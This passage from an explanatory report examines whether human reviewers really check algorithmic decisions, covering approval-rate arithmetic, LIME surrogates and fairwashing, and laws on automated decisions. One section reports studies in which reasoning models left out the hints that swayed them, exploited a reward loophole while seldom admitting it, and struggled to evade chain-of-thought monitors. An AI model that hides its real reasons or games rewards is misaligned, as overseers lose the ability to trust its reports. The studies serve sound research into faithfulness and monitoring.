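An approval rate on its own says little, as the reviewers who each approved 980 of 1,000 recommendations showed earlier. It says much more once we know how accurate the model is. Every error that a reviewer catches uses up a rejection, so the reviewer can't catch more errors than there are rejections:

largest possible share of errors caught = (1 − approval rate) ÷ (1 − model's accuracy)

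If the result is above 1, the limit is 100%. Suppose a reviewer approves 99% of recommendations and so rejects 10 in every 1,000.

| Model's accuracy | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Most that 10 rejections could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10% |
| 95% | 50 | 20% |
| 99% | 10 | 100% |
| 99.8% | 2 | 100% |

If a reviewer approves 99% of the recommendations of a model that is 90% accurate, they must be letting at least nine in ten errors through. If the model is 99% accurate, the same approval rate could come from a flawless reviewer or from one who rejects 1% of files at random. So a newspaper report that officials accept 99% of an algorithm's recommendations is very worrying if the algorithm is mediocre, but if the algorithm is excellent, the figure is almost no evidence of how well they review.

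A lower approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful, either. A reviewer who randomly rejects one in ten of the 90% accurate model's recommendations will catch 10 errors per 1,000 recommendations and wrongly reject 90 good ones. This reviewer would still meet Wagner's standard of regularly disagreeing with the machine. An office that set a quota for rejections might get this behaviour.

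### What Michigan's two error rates show

MIDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection system, was wrong in 93% of its fraud findings when it acted alone and in 44% when a human reviewer took part. It is unclear how much of that gap is due to the reviewers, because they may have received different kinds of cases from those MIDAS decided alone.

If the reviewers started with accusations like those MIDAS made alone, only 7 in every 100 were right. For 56% of their findings to be right, they could then have confirmed at most 12 or 13 of those 100 accusations (7 ÷ 0.56 = 12.5), even if they never cleared a guilty person. They would have had to reject at least 87% of the accusations, which would make them unusually sceptical reviewers.

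The reviewers may instead have received stronger cases. If the system sent people the accusations with more evidence, for instance, the error rate would have been lower even if the reviewers had approved everything. Both explanations could easily be partly true. Records of how many accusations the reviewers rejected would help greatly in settling the question, because if 93% of the accusations were wrong at the start, a reviewer who confirmed half of them could not have ended with findings that were only 44% wrong.

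The comparison does show that having a person involved was not much of a safeguard. But it also leaves out any real fraud that reviewers dismissed, since the error rates cover only findings of fraud, and it doesn't measure whether the reviewers understood the accusations they confirmed.

### Which records would settle the question

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, but averages can mislead. A doctor who signed 99 claims in 0.2 seconds each and spent 100 seconds on the hundredth would average 1.2 seconds per claim, even though she examined one with some care and the rest not at all. A log of which documents she opened, and whether she opened them before or after deciding, would be more informative. The caseworker in the benefits office would seem careful if judged by time alone, because he spends several minutes looking for something wrong with the claim after the score has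 determined his decision.

The best evidence is how often reviewers overrule recommendations that are known to be wrong. To find such cases, an office could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of approved cases again without seeing the algorithm's output. It could also add files with deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue. This wouldn't take many files. A reviewer who catches 6% of such errors would spot at least one in a set of 50 about 95% of the time, so a reviewer who approves all 50 is probably catching fewer than 6%. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because almost anyone would notice a wrong name.

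Offices learn about some errors from appeals, but the people who appeal are a poor sample. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. ProPublica reported figures from the chair of a congressional committee on a separate Cigna business, its privately run Medicare Advantage plans for older Americans. Patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, 16 of every 100 refusals were overturned, 4 were upheld, and patients did not appeal the other 80. If every overturned refusal was a mistake, the true error rate could be anywhere from 16% to 96%. Even the lower figure may overstate how careless the reviewers were, because patients can send in new information when they appeal.

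An office can also check whether reviewers respond when the model changes. If an update makes the recommendations worse and the overrule rate stays the same, the reviewers probably aren't checking much. The office can do this without planting false files, but it has to notice that its model got worse.

Reasons copied from one file to another may suggest that staff did not examine the cases, but they do not prove it. Thousands of claims may have the same fault, and a conscientious official might use the same sentence for all of them. Where staff choose reasons from a menu, as in IPIC, every reason is a copy. A more revealing test, as with the payslips, is whether staff excuse the same fault when the algorithm recommends the opposite.

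Institutions have little reason to publish data like this, but a court can make them hand it over. The two sides in the California lawsuit reported in August, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that its witnesses had begun giving sworn evidence. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. If Cigna's software recorded when each doctor opened and signed each batch, those records could settle the dispute over the 1.2-second figure.

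## Do explanations from the model give the reviewer real understanding?

A caseworker who opens every document in the file still can't tell why the model scored the claim at 0.87. Some vendors' tools display an explanation, such as "frequent address changes", next to each recommendation. But the usual methods for producing these explanations don't derive them from the model's inner workings.

### Fitting a simple model to a complicated one

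Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. It is a post-hoc method, which means that it examines a finished model from outside. It needs only to send the model inputs and record the outputs:

1. Make many altered copies of the claim, changing a few details in each.
2. Run every copy through the model and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the real claim.
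4. Fit a simple model to the weighted scores and read off its coefficients.

The simple model is called a local surrogate, because it stands in for the real model around one case. LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

- z is an altered copy of the claim, and the sum runs over all the copies.
- f(z) is the real model's score for that copy.
- g(z) is the surrogate's score for it.
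- π(z) is the copy's weight.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which keeps the surrogate short enough to read.

Suppose the tool uses two facts about the claimant: she moved four times last year, and she earned £700 last month. It makes copies of her case in which she has a settled address, no earnings, or both, and each change halves a copy's weight in the fit. With invented scores for these cases, the best-fitting surrogate starts at 0.27 and adds 0.52 for the moves and 0.07 for the earnings.

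| Version of the claim | Model's score | Weight | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves, £700 (the real claim) | 0.87 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Settled address, £700 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Four moves, no earnings | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Settled address, no earnings | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The surrogate is never off by more than 0.03, and its coefficients correctly show which factor mattered most. A caseworker who saw them could truthfully write that the model recommended refusal mainly because of the address changes.

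Now suppose somebody sets the tool to make smaller alterations, so that the copies have three, four or five moves and earnings of £600, £700 or £800. The model treats everyone with more than two moves the same way, so the scores of these copies depend only on earnings. They are 0.86 for £600, 0.87 for £700 and 0.88 for £800. The best surrogate is now 0.80 plus 0.01 for every £100 earned, with a coefficient of zero for moving house, and it fits all nine copies perfectly.

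The caseworker would read this as "earnings" and might well put that in the letter. If the claimant then proved that she had earned nothing, her score would fall only to 0.78. The second surrogate correctly shows which small changes would alter the score, but the caseworker wants to know why the score is so high. LIME is designed only to match the model near the case, so the tool hasn't malfunctioned. But someone chose how much the copies could differ from the real claim, and that choice determined which reason LIME produced.

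*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) criticises related methods that produce statements like "you would have been paid if you had earned less". It argues that many of them are misleading because they don't reliably identify which inputs cause which outputs.

### Choosing a flattering surrogate

If several surrogates fit about equally well, an institution can pick the one that looks best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues called this "fairwashing" in "Fairwashing: the risk of rationalization" (2019). They took models that were trained on real data about income and reoffending and that treated groups unequally. They then searched for and found short lists of if-then rules that closely matched the models' outputs while treating the groups much more equally. An institution could publish such a list as an explanation of its model, and an outsider who compared the two would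 be impressed by how often they agreed.

An example shows how this is possible. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 disabled claimants (30%) and 90 of 900 others (10%). A surrogate refuses 12 of the disabled claimants, all of whom the model also refused, and 108 of the others, including all 90 the model refused. The surrogate refuses 12% of each group, so it shows no inequality, yet it agrees with the model on 964 of the 1,000 claims.

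The 36 disagreements reveal it because they affect 18% of the disabled claimants but only 2% of everyone else. *Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi et al., 2022) proposes a similar test for fairwashing, which compares how the surrogate and the model disagree in different groups. An auditor needs the real model's outputs to run this test, and a refused claimant cannot get them.

The model's owner can also cheat without choosing the surrogate. LIME's altered copies often look odd, because changing details at random produces combinations that real people rarely have. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated by race or sex on real cases but switched to a harmless rule whenever the input looked like one of these copies. The explanations then showed the harmless rule. The same approach fooled SHAP, which also varies a model's inputs and divides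 among the features the difference between a case's score and an average score.

Both papers show what a dishonest owner could do, but not that any institution has done it. The more ordinary risk at the benefits office is that a manager ends up with a fairwashed explanation without intending to deceive anyone. When she compares explanation tools, she will naturally prefer the one whose reasons sound like reasons for refusing benefits, and "earnings" sounds much more like one than "moved house".

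### Models that people can read

Rudin (2019) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that institutions should stop using surrogates and use models that people can read directly. Rudin's main reason is that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model everywhere, the institution could use it instead. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 90% of cases misdescribes it on the other 10%, and the person reading the explanation doesn't know which kind of case they are looking at.

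Rudin argued that, contrary to the usual objection, readable models are often about as accurate as unreadable ones when the data are in tables with meaningful columns. In one of the paper's examples, three rules that use only age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. If the benefits model uses a table of address history, earnings and past claims, the office could probably replace it with one the caseworker can read. He and the managers who approved the rules would then see that moving house counted against people.

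A readable model doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch its mistakes, however. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw a simple model whose workings were displayed were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. This suggests that understanding how a model works and spotting where it goes wrong are separate skills, and a reviewer needs the second at least as much. The finding doesn't refute Rudin, since readable models also help the people who design and audit a system, as the pneumonia case showed.

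Rudin's advice is also harder to follow now that institutions use language models. Nobody has a three-rule substitute for a system that reads a hearing transcript and drafts a ruling, as Nevada's tool does.

### When a language model writes its own rationale

A language model can produce a recommendation and a fluent paragraph of reasons in a second or two, without any surrogate model. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has compared explanations of image-recognition systems to the way people justify their own snap judgements, which is a different task from making them. He told Communications of the ACM that someone may cite the pointy ears and the tail, but "that doesn't actually explain why you recognized it as a cat".

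Researchers call a model's account of its reasoning faithful if it matches what drove the output. An unfaithful account can be plausible, but the reasons it gives did not drive the recommendation, just as the payslips did not drive the refusal. Faithfulness is easier to test in a model than in a caseworker, because a researcher can rerun the same case with one thing changed.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. So in most cases where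 the hint changed the answer, a reader of the reasoning would not have learned about the hint. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

In a further experiment, they trained a model on tasks with a loophole that earned full marks for wrong answers. The model learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six versions of the experiment, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

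In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and the same question with the rivers swapped. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This is close to the reversal test, since the model supplies good reasons for whichever answer it gives. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself this way on 13% of question pairs, compared with only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering.

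The same model does very badly in one study and very well in the other because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted omissions only among cases where the hint had already changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among all their question pairs. A model could rarely be swayed and still fail to disclose the influence in most of the cases where it was. For a claimant, the first figure matters more if the model has picked up an irrelevant cue, while the second offers more reassurance about how often that happens with simple factual questions.

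There is also evidence that written reasoning is more reliable on harder problems. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that models have much more difficulty hiding what they are doing when they need the written steps to do it. A model that has to add up twelve months of earnings will probably show the sum, but a postcode or a foreign name can influence it without it writing anything down. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the rates for a model an office buys today could be better or worse.

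Suppose the benefits office switches to a language model. The model recommends refusal because of the address changes, but the rationale on the screen reads, "The claimant has not provided sufficient evidence of her loss of income. Two payslips are missing." The caseworker checks that they are missing and pastes the text into the letter. He has invented nothing, and he may sincerely believe he is passing on the model's reasons. The claimant receives the same rationalisation as before, but now a machine has written it. The office also loses a possible warning, because a caseworker who has to search for a ground himself might notice how weak it is.

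### The experiment with 228 evaluators

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested what such rationales do to reviewers. The researchers, from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT's social-enterprise programme Solve, recruited 228 people to screen 48 real entries to a Solve competition on health equity. In 3,002 decisions, the evaluators passed an entry to the next round or rejected it under one of three conditions:

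- human only, with no AI help;
- black box, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject;
- narrative, with the same kind of recommendation and a written rationale.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, describes the rationales as plausible narratives that don't reveal the model's inner workings. So evaluators in the narrative condition read a persuasive text, much like the paragraph about the payslips, that gave them no real insight into GPT-4.

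Evaluators with AI help agreed with GPT-4 more often than those without it. The conference abstract gives the increase as 19%, but the working-paper abstract, as reposted by the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2025), gives it as 19 percentage points. The second is probably right, because the technology company Okoone's summary of a later version of the study, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, reports a gap of roughly 21 points, with agreement rates of 54% for people working alone and about 75% in both AI conditions.

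Agreement was about 75% with or without a rationale, so the rationale can't have mattered much on average, but it did affect some decisions. The competition had objective criteria, which evaluators could check against the entry, and subjective ones, which called for an opinion. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on subjective grounds, evaluators who saw a rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. The rationale made no significant difference when the grounds were objective or when GPT-4 recommended passing the entry. The pattern was the same for the 72 experts and the 156 other screeners.

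The researchers judged quality by comparing the evaluators' decisions with those of independent experts. The 2025 abstract reports that both AI conditions beat human-only screening, with no difference in quality between them. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the later version as finding that black-box recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". In both versions, adding rationales made evaluators more compliant but no more accurate.

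The explanations also changed which mistakes people made. According to Okoone, evaluators in the narrative condition passed fewer entries that the experts would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that the experts would have passed. Evaluators with AI help were 9 points more likely to reject an entry, and even someone who rejects more entries at random will let fewer bad ones through and turn away more good ones. So the change in errors doesn't by itself show that evaluators got worse at telling good entries from bad. Competition organisers may prefer a stricter screen, but in a benefits office the extra errors would mean wrongly refusing people money.

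The researchers' interpretation, which Wright quotes, is that "narratives suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". A productive override is when a person rejects a wrong recommendation. The evidence fits this interpretation, although a panel of four experts, the number Okoone gives, can't settle whether a health project deserves funding. GPT-4 is also an old model now. A newer one would probably give better recommendations and write more convincing reasons for the wrong ones, and we can't tell from the experiment which would matter more.

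### Fairness charts and parole

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans with no special expertise to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles came from COMPAS data. Each participant made decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in an order that varied between participants. The chart showed how biased the AI was, against whom, and which features contributed. It therefore explained what might be wrong with the model, unlike GPT-4's case for its own recommendation.

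The gap between participants' accuracy on Black and white candidates was 26.6 percentage points when they worked alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts. Several other measures of racial and sex bias fell too. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

The fall in bias may be largely a statistical artefact, because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. Daish and colleagues measured each person's gap without regard to its direction, so luck always adds to it and never cancels out, and luck adds more when there are fewer decisions. Suppose that nobody is biased at all and everyone has a 60% chance of being right about each candidate. The gaps would then look like this:

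| Condition | Decisions per person | Racial accuracy gap in the study | Gap from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | about 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | about 19 |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | about 14 |

Chance alone would produce nearly the same decline. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers made no significant difference, but it is hard to see how that could be true for this measure. Repeating the study with equal numbers of decisions would settle the question.

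They also report that the share of parole denials that were right rose from 45% to 53% with recommendations and 63% with charts. The 45% figure is odd. Half the candidates had reoffended, so if participants were right 60% of the time overall, more than half of all their denials must have been right. The average is probably lower because each participant counted equally, including those who denied parole only once or twice, and small numbers of decisions would make that problem worse.

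The charts can't have given anyone real understanding of the AI, because there was no AI. To control how much bias participants saw, the researchers made the recommendations right half the time and produced the charts with a random number generator. Participants agreed with the recommendations 59% of the time without charts and 57% with them, which is not a significant difference.

An explanation that shows signs of bias can make people suspicious of a recommendation without helping them tell whether it is wrong. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a study in which participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted words relevant to the task. Those extra overrides were no more accurate.

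### Explanations with nothing behind them

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would be swayed by explanations that, unknown to them, had no connection to how the AI made its predictions. Eighty people read the lyrics and heard 20 seconds of each of ten old Eurovision songs, then guessed whether each had come first or last in the contest. They then saw an AI's predictions, supposedly based on each song's title, singer, country and lyrics, and could change their answers. The predictions were right exactly half the time. Half the participants also saw an explanation for each prediction. The researchers had ChatGPT write these explanations after telling it that a randomly chosen line of the lyrics had mattered most.

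Participants switched to the AI's answer in only 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them, whether or not they saw explanations. Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who didn't. Those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, but only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

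This result seems to contradict the experiment with 228 evaluators, but the Eurovision participants had already committed to an answer, and people tend to stick to what they have said. So few participants in either group switched answers that a study of this size could have detected only a very large effect from the explanations.

The participants' comments are more informative. Some explanations included praise for the singer's "emotive delivery" or the "upbeat tempo", even though the system had only the lyrics, and nobody pointed this out. Of the 23 people who commented on how plausible the explanations were, only two called them implausible, although one noticed that they contradicted each other. So people resisted the AI's advice without recognising the flaws in its explanations. A caseworker who resisted a bad recommendation in this way would help the claimant, but would be no better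 able to detect a false account of the model.

### What the reviewer can check

Explanations help in some experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. They followed fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos contrasts this with an earlier reading comprehension experiment, in which checking the AI's explanation took as much effort as doing the task, and people accepted the AI's decision. On this account, a reviewer may skip a long rationale because reading it takes as much effort as deciding the case, rather than out of laziness.

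The 228-evaluator experiment suggests the same thing. Rationales made evaluators more likely to follow GPT-4's recommendations on subjective criteria, where there was nothing to look up, but not on objective ones. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale. Perhaps the rationale gave them something specific to test. But nobody was assigned to click more, so they may have disagreed from the start and been looking for support.

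The benefits caseworker can usually check whether the facts in an explanation are true, but not whether they affected the model's recommendation. If the screen shows "savings above the limit, bank statement, page 3", he can turn to page 3. If the balance is over the limit, he may have an independent justification for refusing the claim. But to learn whether the savings affected the recommendation, he would need someone to change the balance, run the claim again and see whether the score changed.

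If the model's explanation cites "four moves in the past year", the reviewer could look up the dates and might find a letter from a women's refuge that explains the moves. He would have nothing to look up if it cites only an "overall pattern consistent with ineligible claims", however well the rest of the explanation is written.

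## What does the law require of the reviewer and of the reasons given?

If the claimant takes the benefits office to court, she can challenge the refusal in two ways. She can argue that the model really made the decision, so the office must follow the special rules on automated decisions even though a caseworker signed it. Or she can challenge the sentence about the payslips, because courts in many countries restrict which reasons an office may use to defend a decision. These arguments belong to different branches of law, and whether either succeeds depends on where the office is.

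### Article 22 and the "token gesture"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree, as a refusal of income support does. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Under Article 15 they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

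Most disputes are about the word "solely". Article 22 doesn't apply if a human really takes part in the decision, so an organisation has a motive to add a human who does nothing. In guidelines they last revised in February 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also accept that a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account, in a passage reproduced in a Leiden law professor's slides on Zwenneblog (2022).

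The caseworker has the authority to pay the claim. He also looked through most of the file, and he could say that he took the payslips into account. That is true if it only means he looked at them, but not if it means he let them affect the decision, because he would have refused the claim with or without them. The guidelines support the stricter reading, because they treat a decision as solely automated if, for example, somebody routinely applies automatic profiles without any actual influence on the result. But the guidelines are not legislation, and the claimant would still need evidence of what the caseworker did.

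### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. As the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) recounts, a woman asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score after a lender turned her down. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

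The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, SCHUFA would not owe the woman an explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally wouldn't know how the score was produced. The claimant in the benefits office has the same difficulty getting an explanation.

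The CJEU judges relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and did not investigate whether anybody at the bank had read the loan application. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling therefore depends on a finding of fact. A court that found that banks often lent to people with low scores could reach the opposite result, and the CJEU gave no percentage at which a score becomes a decision.

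A high rate of agreement with the model is also weak evidence that staff rely on it, for the same reason that a high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Staff who decided every claim before seeing the score would still agree with a good model nearly every time.

It is debatable whether the ruling covers an office that runs its own model. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved and that this left a gap in protection. If the office both calculates the score and refuses the claim, the claimant knows whom to ask, and a court might consider only whether the caseworker's involvement was meaningful. But it would be odd if a score counted as a decision only when an outside company produced it. An office that buys its scores from a vendor is in much the same position as the bank.

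Winning this argument wouldn't necessarily get the claimant her money. The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. But a national law could authorise the office's model if it included safeguards, which the Court said must include sound statistical methods, steps to minimise errors, and a right to human intervention. So if the claimant proved that her reviewer didn't count, she might only get a new review by someone else.

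### Uber's risk team

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's human reviewers met the law's requirements. Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, Uber said that software had flagged the drivers using dozens of rules and that two members of its risk team had then made the decision. Under internal protocols, these employees also had to analyse other facts.

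The court was not satisfied with the protocols. Uber hadn't explained how the employees had influenced the decisions, and there was no evidence that it had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. The court found that the decisions about those three were solely automated. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a summary from an EU agency, reports that the court considered the reviews "only a symbolic act".

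The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made it plausible enough that a human had really intervened. It makes sense for a court to look for an interview, since the driver may give the reviewer information the software doesn't have. But an employee can make up his mind before the interview starts. If the caseworker phoned each claimant for five minutes before refusing the claim, the office would have a much better defence, even though the caseworker could still write the same sentence about the payslips.

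The court also ordered Uber to give the three drivers meaningful information about the automated decisions, and it rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding everything. Metikoš (2023) writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note on this and two related rulings, that the information had to cover the factors considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber still hadn't obeyed the order, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, from the drivers' union ADCU.

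Metikoš criticises the court for giving this right only to people subject to solely automated decisions, which leaves out everyone whose case a person formally decides with crucial help from an algorithm. Austria's data protection authority had read the same article more broadly in 2020, and Metikoš hopes that its reading will prevail. On the Dutch reading, the decision subject loses her right to learn how the algorithm worked if the reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful. That would be fair if the reviewer had really replaced the algorithm's judgement with their own. But Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) observed in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that many of the risks are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated.

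### The AI Act's slower timetable

The EU's AI Act of 2024 can apply to decisions that are not "solely" automated. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

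These articles would help the caseworker, who now sees only a word and a number. But they mostly concern what a reviewer is able to do. An office could train him, give him a button to override the model, and tell him about automation bias, and he could still follow the score every time.

Article 86 matters more to the claimant. It gives people the right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a significant decision and of the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a compliance guide from agentliability-eu, notes that the organisation using the system owes this explanation and that the provider must supply the information needed to write it. The claimant could ask the office what the model had done, even though the caseworker signed the decision. But the office could only tell her what it knew. A manager who believed that the caseworker had weighed the evidence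 might reply that the system made a recommendation, that an officer considered it, and that the main element was the missing payslips.

None of this will help her soon. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of those standards had come out by then. According to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the present dates are:

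| Provision | Start date |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, if the general start date applies |

The last row is uncertain because the EU postponed the provisions of the Act that define a high-risk system, but not Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended rule on dates, lists no exception for Article 86. An office that received a request today could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that its own older model has until 2030. The claimant could reply that Annex III already names her kind of case.

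### Britain and California define the human

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22 with effect from February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The new rules also relax the old prohibition. Organisations may automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, still face tighter limits.

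The British wording counts against the caseworker. The score is profiling, and he followed it. His own contribution was to find something to write, so he was involved in justifying the decision rather than taking it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues would count influence on either, but the Act mentions only taking the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test could become easier or harder to meet.

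California has the most detailed definition. Regulations from its privacy agency apply to businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care, and the businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. Under these rules, a human is involved only if they:

- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
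- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If no human meets all three conditions, the business must notify people before it uses the technology, explain its logic on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The regulations don't cover government agencies such as the benefits office. If they did, the caseworker would probably fail the first condition, although a lawyer might argue that knowing high scores mean refusal is enough to interpret the 0.87. He would also have trouble with the last condition, which refers to an analysis he never did.

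A separate California law, in force since January 2025, is stricter for health insurers. It requires a licensed professional to decide whether treatment is medically necessary and to consider the patient's clinical history when doing so. A doctor who signed denials without opening any patient records, as former Cigna employees described, could hardly comply, even if the doctor was qualified and free to disagree.

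### Explaining what the system did

If a decision does count as automated, the organisation has to explain it, and the CJEU clarified how in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check indicated that she might not pay. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company believed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or the court, which would decide how much she could see.

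The words "actually applied" rule out a rationalisation such as the sentence about the payslips, because the model never used the payslips. An honest answer would have to mention the address changes.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have altered the result. Such an explanation is easy to understand, but somebody has to choose which change to report. In the example used earlier to illustrate LIME, the claimant's score would fall from 0.87 to 0.33 with a settled address and to 0.78 with no earnings. If the office told her only about the earnings, its explanation would be accurate but would omit the address, which affected her score far more. A court that took "actually applied" seriously should reject that explanation, though it would need somebody to run the model again to discover the omission.

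In 2018 France's Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld a law that allowed officials to base some decisions entirely on an algorithm, but it set conditions. The administration must master the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to the person concerned. An algorithm that can revise its own rules may be the sole basis of a decision only if the administration controls and validates the revisions. If the rules have to stay secret, the administration may not rely on the algorithm alone.

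The ban on self-revising algorithms doesn't cover most trained models, because developers usually freeze a model after training it, so it doesn't change while an office is using it. The duty to master the algorithm is harder to meet, because an office may be unable to explain even a frozen neural network. That duty would probably rule out a fully automatic version of the benefits model, since nobody in the office knows what the score depends on.

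By adding a caseworker, the office could argue that the algorithm was no longer the sole basis for the decision. That argument is less useful in France, where the administrative code also covers decisions that an algorithm only helped to produce. On request, the office must disclose how and how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used, and which parameters and weights it applied to the person's situation, unless a legally protected secret prevents this. Of the rules covered here, this one comes closest to requiring an office to say whether it refused because of the score or the payslips. The office could still answer wrongly if it relied on the caseworker's own account of how he decided.

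### Reasons that come too late

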